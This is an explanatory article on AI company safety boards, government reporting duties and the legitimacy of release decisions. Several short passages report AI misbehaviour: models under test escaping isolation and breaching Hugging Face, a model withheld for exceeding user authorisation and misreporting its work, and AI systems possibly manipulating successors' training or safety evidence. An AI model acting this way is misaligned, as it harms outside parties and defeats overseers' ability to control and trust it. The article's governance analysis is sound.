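# Company AI safety boards, their limited legitimacy, and mandatory reporting to government

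## What internal safety boards and reporting duties are

An internal safety board is a body within an AI company's governance that reviews the safety of the company's AI. It may be a committee of directors, a trust or a group of managers, and in some companies it can hold back a model's release. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give government specified information about AI models, the safety work behind them or incidents involving them. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early paper released by OpenAI, limited the term to highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A model has to be tested before anyone can tell whether it meets that definition, so laws often use the amount of training computation instead. Companies that train frontier models, such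 as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

Once training ends, someone at the company has to judge whether the model is safe enough to use or release. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, or for how it told them about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. Test scores can't determine how much of one to give up for the other, so it matters who makes the judgement.

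### The path of a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a written policy in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Staff first run automated evaluations for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. They may then run slower and more expensive checks, sometimes with outside experts. The company uses these tests to judge whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. Staff describe the model's abilities in one report and the safeguards around it in another.

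The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI managers from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has named, receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive may also decide without the group's participation, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse those decisions.

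The managers advise the chief executive, whose decision stands unless the directors overrule it, and the directors can act only on what they know about. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. The panel found a more basic problem at Google DeepMind, where it remained unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's rules identify the decision-maker, but outsiders may still not learn who made a particular decision. Jain's statement on GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News quoted it, gave the company's reasons but didn't say which person or group had made the decision.

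In some cases, Anthropic places a check earlier in the process. A developer may justify going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, meaning that its model adds little to the dangers competitors' models already create. When Anthropic relies on that argument, its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. This is stronger than a power to reverse decisions, because the directors and trustees can stop the model by withholding consent. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He called it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

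Chief executives can also announce restraint themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

These procedures change often. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November the company described a process with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The process as described still includes the advisory group and the directors' committee, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's determinations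 "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

Internal use is a company's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. It can begin well before the public sees the model, and the model can cause harm during that time. CBS News reported that in the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face. No decision about release could have prevented this, because the models were still being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers a less visible danger, which is that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review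 before internal deployment.

OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise called for safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, even if the company did not plan to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity.

### Kinds of internal safety board

The bodies that review these decisions get their authority from different sources. A board of directors has legal authority over the company and can replace its senior executives, and a committee of directors is backed by that authority. The current example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, and covers safety practices across all of OpenAI (OpenAI Foundation, 2026). Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified in court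 that the committee delayed model releases, according to the advocacy site Not For Private Gain (2026). The weakness of directors is that many work part-time and rely on what management tells them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial interest in the company, influences decisions mainly through the directors it elects. It also has some direct powers. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

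OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example of a management review group. Its members work at the company and know the models and the teams. Executives appoint them for one-year terms and also appoint the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Schuett and colleagues write that people inside a company get information more easily than outsiders, but management can disband their group, and they have less protection when they argue for something unwelcome.

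An advisory council, usually made up of outsiders, offers opinions but has no power over the company. The record of such councils is poor. Google closed its eight-member council a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon then set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain, to comment on a limited number of products. This is the most recent case that Schuett and colleagues describe, and Axon is not a frontier developer. OpenAI's framework instead lets the advisory group consult individual outside experts when it chooses.

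Internal auditors also work inside the company, but they check whether its risk management works and whether staff follow its rules. They do not normally decide whether a particular model should be released. Outside evaluators examine particular models under agreements with the developer, but they have no role in its governance. In November 2026 OpenAI signed such agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to place six people at the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A regulator differs from all of these because its authority comes from law, and the company does not appoint its staff and cannot close it down.

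### Design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote about "ethics boards", meaning collective bodies that promote ethical behavior in an organisation, but they focused on leading AI developers and on threats to the lives and safety of large numbers of people. They divided the design into five choices that a company setting up a safety board has to make.

| Design choice | Main options | What depends on it |
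|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret principles, hear whistleblowers | The expertise and time that members need |
| Legal structure | A separate entity under contract, or a unit inside the company | Independence on one side, access to information on the other |
| Membership | Who appoints and removes members; their number, expertise, hours and pay | Whether the company can steer the board over time |
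| Decision rules | Majority, quorum, who can call a meeting, whether decisions bind | Whether the board can act at all, and how fast |
| Resources | Funding, information, outside help | How closely the board can examine a case |

Some routine procedural rules greatly affect what a board can do. If the rules require a very large majority, the board may be unable to decide against a release. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond properly to an emergency. A board that meets twice a year, as Axon's first one did, can hardly examine the evidence on a new model before each launch.

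Even a board whose decisions bind the company has limited power over it. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, and it rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, not on the release of AI models. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members, which gives the board some distance from Meta. A company that defied a contractually binding decision would face, at worst, liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be very difficult or impossible to make the decisions of a body inside the company legally binding. Such a body has to rely on softer pressure. Its members can publish their advice or resign, and employees can threaten to leave, which is a serious threat if the company struggles to find skilled staff.

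### Reporting duties

A safety board can do its work well without government or the public learning what it found. Reporting duties are meant to change that, and they grew out of safety frameworks that companies first published voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, then required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each company still writes its own.

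Reporting duties take three forms. The first requires the company to publish a framework or a report on a model. This counts as reporting to government because officials can compare the company's conduct with what it published. The second is a confidential routine report, which the company sends to an authority on a schedule or at a set point in a model's life. It can contain details that would help attackers or competitors if they were public. The third is an incident report, which the company must file after a particular event, usually by a deadline.

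OpenAI's paperwork shows how these fit together. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under California's law. In the European Union, it serves as the public summary of a safety and security framework under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. OpenAI documents its risk assessment for each covered model in a model report, which California's law calls a transparency report. Under its accident response plan, staff investigate an event, decide whether any law requires a report, and gather the information for the authorities.

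OpenAI keeps this document separate from the Preparedness Framework that its advisory group applies. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic makes a similar separation, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addressing further legal requirements in other documents.

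The separation matters in practice because the documents set different thresholds for harm. Catastrophic risk generally means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold. OpenAI's legal document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework concerns "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for still more extreme risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore meet the threshold in OpenAI's legal document but fall far below the one in its Preparedness Framework. A safety board that considered only the risks in its company's voluntary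 policy could miss some that the law covers.

Reporting differs from audit and licensing. A report contains the developer's own account of its models and safety work. In an audit, someone else, who may or may not be independent of the company, checks that account against the evidence. Reporting and audits don't necessarily take the release decision away from the developer, but licensing does, because the government must approve a product before the company may release it, as with new medicines. Under a reporting duty alone, a developer can file an alarming report and release the model the same day, unless another law prevents it.

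Some proposals fall between these categories. Anthropic has written that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. That goes well beyond reporting, and it would amount to licensing if developers had to wait for the decision before releasing a model. Governments can also intervene after a release without a licensing system. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

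## Legitimacy and why a company board lacks it

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger other people, which is different from the skill to make them well. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it until the patient agrees. Similarly, a company's safety board may judge a model correctly without having any right to accept the remaining danger on everyone else's behalf.

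### Believed authority and real authority

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Opinion polls measure only sociological legitimacy. A company could win the public's trust through good publicity without gaining any right to decide for the public, and a fair regulator could be unpopular.

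Normative legitimacy gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to go along with a decision. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow a rule even if it seems pointless. If a safety board had this kind of legitimacy, outsiders would have a reason to accept its approval of a model, or at least not to obstruct it, even when they thought the board had misjudged the danger. That is a lot to ask of outsiders, but a board doesn't have to be perfect to be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to support only fully just institutions, and that the right response to a legitimate but flawed institution is to reform it.

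Their theory concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which issue rules and penalise those who break them. An AI company exposes the public to danger rather than issuing it rules, and the argument against company boards depends on treating the two situations alike. They are alike in that people have no more say over a risk someone else chose than over a rule someone else made, and they can at least disobey a rule. One could object that a company that endangers people needs to compensate them after an accident, not to have a right to rule.

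Political scientists who study the European Union have identified three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf described two of them, and Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the third. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, define them as follows:

- Input legitimacy depends on who authorises decisions. It comes from citizens' participation and from governments' responsiveness to them.
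- Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the institution makes its decisions: whether decision-makers are accountable, and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups.

Schmidt and Wood explain that a good process (throughput) can't compensate for bad results (output) or for shutting citizens out (input), although a bad process can discredit both the results and the participation. Throughput differs in this way from input and output, which scholars often assume can offset each other. This limits what better board design can achieve. Voting rules, meeting schedules and access to outside help all improve how a board decides, but none of them gives the public a part in the decision.

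### What the public believes

Few Americans think AI companies should have the last word on safety. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". Forty-nine per cent chose "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". Only 15% preferred to give companies the final say, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35% were unsure. If anything, the wording favored the companies, because only their option included a reason. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at nearly the same rate.

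Support for the government was weaker when Verasight asked about a real company. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

The gap was wider in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the same month. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. These figures warrant a little more caution than Verasight's, because the institute is an advocacy-minded sponsor and drew its sample from opt-in online panels. Similarly, over 70% of Americans in Anthropic's own survey that June wanted government to play a role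 in regulating AI.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, only 16% of Americans said each company should be allowed to write its own rules, while 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set. Almost the same share, 54%, wanted the government to write the rules. People could evidently favour both, but they rejected each company judging itself, and 72% wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, technology companies came fourth among the bodies that adults wanted to determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

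Distrust was still strong in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Support for independent safety standards was 86% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The results came out a day after President Trump announced an agreement for the industry to police itself on safety, in place of new federal rules, but the interviews had finished before the announcement. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

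None of these questions mentioned internal safety boards. Someone who distrusts a chief executive might trust a committee with the power to overrule one. The polls do show that a company can't defend its board's authority by pointing to general public confidence in the industry. Whether the board has the right to decide is a separate matter, and it turns on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

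1. Decisions to use or release a frontier model put risks on people outside the company.
2. Anyone who imposes such risks needs authorisation from the people exposed, or must be accountable to them.
3. The company chooses its safety board, and the board answers to the company.
4. The board's approval therefore cannot stand in for the public's.

### Who bears the risk

AI companies largely accept the first premise. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reproduces the blueprint and examines it clause by clause. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that AI systems are beginning to show abilities that raise concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and other threats to national security. Most victims of such an attack would have no connection with the company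 whose model made it possible. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and at first neither company knew about the intrusion.

Holding a model back can also hurt people outside the company. The AI Policy Institute summarises the sceptics' case that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice some of those gains. If that's right, a cautious board that delays a useful model may cause deaths. This is a good reason not to treat refusal as the safe default, but it doesn't strengthen the company's claim to decide alone, because the public has a stake in the decision either way.

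The marginal-risk argument may hold for a single model. But if five companies each approve a release because they judge that it adds little risk, the public bears the combined risk, and no one has decided whether the total is acceptable.

### How other industries get permission

Taken literally, the second premise could rule out many ordinary activities. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking each one first, and no factory could open if every neighbour had a veto. Buchanan and Keohane address a similar problem when they consider whether an international institution needs the consent of every state. They reject this requirement, partly because it would let tyrannies block institutions that protect people. A workable version of the premise would require public rules about which risks are acceptable, made by a body that the people exposed to those risks can influence.

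Carmakers and drug companies operate under rules of this kind. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration, and argues that AI has no equivalent safeguard. American carmakers have more freedom because they certify their own vehicles, but they must certify them to federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a vehicle has a dangerous defect. The carmaker example is more useful for AI because it shows that a company's own engineers can properly approve a product when the public has set the standard and can enforce it.

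AI companies are subject to some public rules, but California's SB 53 holds each large developer to a safety framework whose content the developer chose.

Companies could reply that the public has already given permission. Elected politicians know that these companies decide for themselves when to release models, and have mostly let them continue. The September agreement is better evidence of permission than silence is, because an elected president openly chose self-policing. That gives the companies some input legitimacy, at least in the United States.

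The agreement gives companies little legitimacy. It covers six of them (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) and states no consequences for one that fails to comply, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Schmidt and Wood describe accountability as a process in which decision-makers provide information, others discuss it, and rewards or penalties may follow. An agreement without consequences leaves out the rewards and penalties. Buchanan and Keohane also think it clearly inadequate to say that citizens have consented, in some highly general way, to whatever officials do. A vote for president is even weaker as consent to a company's decision about one model, since the person deciding isn't an official.

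OpenAI accepts something close to the second premise. Its blueprint calls for democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", to determine the rules, safeguards and accountability mechanisms for AI. Khan responds that policymakers would need to develop their own policy to live up to this, since a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not be letting society choose its course. Khan also notes that the blueprint proposes a mandatory government evaluation before release but gives the evaluator no power to block a model. If the evaluation isn't finished by a deadline, the developer can go ahead. The government would contribute evidence, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

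### Expertise and results

Even if nobody authorised the board, companies could defend it by its results. Their staff understand frontier models better than almost anyone else, and on Scharpf's account, good outcomes can make up for low participation. Independent central banks rely partly on this reasoning. Voters don't set interest rates, and many accept this because specialists seem likely to do it better.

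AI companies lack the public measure of performance that central banks have. Anyone can compare the monthly inflation rate with the bank's target. The results of a safety board's decisions are much harder to judge because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a board approves models that each carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that ten such releases all pass without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%. After ten quiet releases, outsiders would have almost no way to tell this board from one that accepted no risk, and the results would clearly distinguish the two only after a catastrophe.

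Outsiders therefore need other evidence, such as test results and reports of near misses, and companies control most of it. Hatheway writes that testing is done in private and that outside audits are limited because they require data and computing power that companies largely manage. Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. A defence based on results is weak if the people it is meant to persuade can't examine those results. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that global institutions must let outsiders help criticise and revise their goals in order to be legitimate.

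Being able to do something also doesn't give an institution the right to do it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against a similar mistake, "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A safety board may be the only group that currently understands a new model well enough to assess it. That is a reason to listen to the board and to help others gain the same understanding, but it doesn't make the board the public's representative.

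### Whom the board answers to

The third premise is true of most internal safety boards because executives or directors appoint the members and can remove them. Some companies have made oversight more independent. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, and Anthropic's trustees hold no financial interest in the company. These arrangements may reduce the influence of profit on decisions, but trustees with a mission to benefit humanity still decide what that requires, and the people exposed to the risk cannot choose the members, question them or vote them out.

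Companies do answer to some people. Shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike how a company handles risk, and customers can buy from someone else. Both groups get something in return for the risks they accept, so it's reasonable to treat them as having consented. But consent counts for less when refusing would cause serious harm to the person who refuses. Buchanan and Keohane argue, for example, that a weak democratic state's participation in the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary if staying out would seriously harm it. An employee whose firm requires them to use an AI system is in a somewhat similar position, and has agreed to much less than the manager who bought it.

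People with no connection to the company have not agreed to anything. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or heard of its maker. They cannot object by selling shares or cancelling a subscription, because they have neither. Even if every shareholder and customer consented, that consent would not cover them. The most serious dangers described in companies' safety frameworks, such as biological weapons, would fall mostly on people like these patients.

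### What follows, and whether government would do better

If the premises hold, it follows only that the public need not treat a board's approval as final, just as it need not rely on a carmaker's certificate if the carmaker also wrote the safety standard. A board can still be right about a model, and its refusal to approve a dangerous one can save lives. Buchanan and Keohane count comparative benefit among their criteria for legitimacy, and a board that can stop a release is better than none. Outsiders therefore have reason to want such boards and to support their work.

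A government's decisions aren't automatically legitimate either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October 2026, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Confidence in the government also shifts with politics. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

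These findings fit with Verasight's better than they first appear to, because a person can believe that the government has the right to make a decision and that the current government makes it badly. People who disapprove of a president's performance are judging results, while Verasight's question about the final say was closer to a question about authority.

Some problems would remain even if the current government performed better. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials in any modern state make many decisions on which citizens never vote, and that the public's influence can weaken along the chain of delegation until it exists only in name. A technical official who reviews an AI model would be near the end of that chain. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners. A model released in California can be used to harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections. A government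 that violates its own citizens' rights also has no legitimacy to pass on to anyone else.

The design of a government review also matters. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to develop options for vetting new models. Hatheway thought a review staffed by intelligence officials and shaped by the companies would be no better than leaving decisions to executives' discretion, especially if it had no consequences.

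Even with these faults, a democratic government has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's board, because the people exposed to the risk can influence its decisions. Americans unhappy with how Congress had handled AI could vote against its members in November 2026, but they had no comparable vote on OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. The advantage is a matter of degree, and it shrinks when officials work in secret or defer to the companies they review.

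### Meta's Oversight Board

The argument is hardest to make about a body that a company created but does not fully control, such as Meta's Oversight Board. Meta launched the board in 2019, after several crises over content moderation on its platforms. Meta pays the members only indirectly, through a trust and a separate company, so a manager who dislikes a ruling can't simply stop paying the person who wrote it.

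The Board can order Meta to leave specific content up or take it down, and Meta has to comply. It can also make recommendations, which Meta may decline. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta adopted roughly three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for an adviser, but the figure doesn't separate full from partial adoption, and Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board.

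The Board's binding power covers only particular items of content, and Meta keeps the final decision on everything the Board can only recommend. An equivalent body at an AI company might be able to order the removal of one harmful answer but have no power over the release of the model that produced it. A board for frontier models would also have to rule before the harm, on evidence about what might happen, because nobody can reverse a biological attack the way Meta can restore a wrongly removed post after the Board rules.

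In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos argued that AI companies should nonetheless learn from the Board's structure. They think legislation is necessary but so slow that other institutions are also needed, and they set out three requirements for the overseers a company should create.

The overseers must first be independent and representative. To be independent, they must be able to bind the company on some matters and make it respond publicly to their other advice. They must also control their own membership, and the company must not be able to withdraw their funding or punish members for unwelcome decisions. Yoshino and Lemos recommend irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Members should come from different regions and cultures, because the effects of AI cross borders.

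They also want overseers to apply standards that the company can't change whenever it finds them inconvenient. A company could commit in advance to its own charter. The Oversight Board goes further by using international human rights law, which Meta didn't write. Overseers should also publish their decisions with reasons, and the public should be able to see how the company responds. Published decisions create precedents and give critics something definite to dispute.

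Yoshino and Lemos find that even Anthropic's arrangements fall short of these standards. They praise its Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but object that the agreement governing it isn't public and that shareholders keep little-understood powers to override the trust.

Their proposal would meet many of the objections to an ordinary internal board. Its effect differs across the three sources of legitimacy:

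| Source of legitimacy | What the proposed overseers would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises decisions | Members from many regions; standards from outside the company | A way for people exposed to the risk to choose or remove members |
| How they make decisions | Binding rulings, secure funding, published reasons, public replies from the company | An outside body that can hold the overseers to account |
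| How good the results are | A public record that outsiders can examine and criticise | Early evidence about rare disasters; details too dangerous to publish |

Requiring a company to publish its overseers' reasoning, and then answer it, would most improve how decisions are made. The company would find it much harder to release a model over a serious objection without anyone noticing. Outsiders could also judge the results better by checking whether the overseers had predicted a problem and whether the company had listened.

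The proposal does much less about who authorises decisions, and one of its strengths makes that problem worse. Overseers who control their own membership, and whom nobody can remove without cause, are protected from the public as well as from the company. Judges in many countries have similar protection, but elected politicians usually write the laws that judges apply and often help appoint them. An AI company's overseers would have neither connection to voters. Choosing members from several continents would bring in more points of view, but being from Brazil would not make a member a representative of Brazilians, who had no part in the choice.

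A company board could gain some of the authority it lacks by applying outside standards. States have negotiated and accepted human rights treaties, for example, so a board that applies them relies on more than its members' opinions. These treaties give fairly direct guidance on whether a company should remove a political post, but far less on whether it should accept a 1% chance of a major cyberattack from a model that could also speed up medical research. To decide that, the board would have to fall back on its members' own values or on a threshold written by the company.

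A company safety board would also exist only if the company wanted one. Meta agreed to its Oversight Board's powers, but no AI company has to do the same. The company least worried about safety would have the most reason to refuse, and people would still be exposed to its models.

Yoshino and Lemos argue that if Meta's decisions about content deserved as much oversight as the Oversight Board provides, decisions about AI deserve at least as much. The Oversight Board's design is therefore a minimum, and a body good enough for disputes over posts may not be good enough for risks to thousands of lives. A company's AI safety board would have a much better claim to decide if a legislature set the limit on acceptable risk and the board judged whether a model stayed within it. Without that limit, a few people the public did not choose would still decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

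## Independence from the company

A safety board with no public mandate can still protect people if it is able to decide against the company. Independence is that ability. An independent board can hold up a profitable model without the company removing its members, cutting off their money, overruling them or keeping facts from them. Companies use the word loosely, and five questions give a more exact picture:

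1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who can remove them?
3. Who pays them, and who pays for their staff and advice?
4. Can they stop a release?
5. Can they demand information?

The safeguards for a board's independence depend on one another. Members appointed by the company can still defy it if it can't remove them, so the rules on removal usually matter more than the rules on appointment. A veto is of little use if members first hear of a model on launch day. The company's control of funding has a slower effect. Few companies would stop a member's fee after an unwelcome vote, but a part-time board with no staff has to rely on management's summary of a long test report.

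None of the questions measures courage or competence. A board could do well on all five and still approve everything that management sent it.

### Three earlier boards

In 2019, Google created an external ethics council and closed it a week later. This shows that a company can close a body it created as soon as that body becomes inconvenient, for any reason. The council had not had time to oppose management, so Google wasn't silencing a critic.

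Members of Axon's ethics board had no enforceable right to be consulted, and nine of them resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for taser-equipped drones. The resignations drew attention to the plan, but a member can resign only once, and Axon remained free to design its next ethics body.

OpenAI's directors had far more power than either group. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, so they could disregard the share price. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for Altman's return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

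That board would have done well on most of the five questions. Investors couldn't vote the directors out, and the directors had legal authority over the whole company. The directors lost because OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff and its main investor, and both stood to lose a great deal of money. But the episode doesn't settle whether a safety board can stop a release. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive and put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk, and employees are much less likely to revolt over a month's delay in releasing a model.

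Companies reply that they designed later structures differently. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen there. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors but can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought a similar crisis was possible. Directors elected by a trust can normally still replace a chief executive.

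OpenAI responded by giving a small committee narrower power over safety and releases. This seems a sound lesson from 2023. A committee can delay one model without threatening the company's survival, so its members have less reason to fear using their power.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. After a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight committee of the board, and Altman left it that September. Peters reported for The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that it could join the full board in delaying a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

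The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members in 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee's remit extends beyond extreme dangers. According to an interview with Kolter in Fortune (2025), it could, for example, hold back a system that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, or a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

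The committee's powers became harder to change in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware announced its decision in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

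Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds cover only anticipated dangers, so a committee limited to enforcing them would have to let an unforeseen danger through.

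The agreement also requires the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule will be hard to enforce because nobody can inspect a director's motives, but it removes the argument that directors owed investors a faster launch.

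California gained some means of holding OpenAI to these terms. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. A company that had set up its committee voluntarily could abolish it without asking anyone. But the notice requirement does not let the attorney general block a change, and the agreement protects the committee only while an attorney general is willing to go to court to enforce it.

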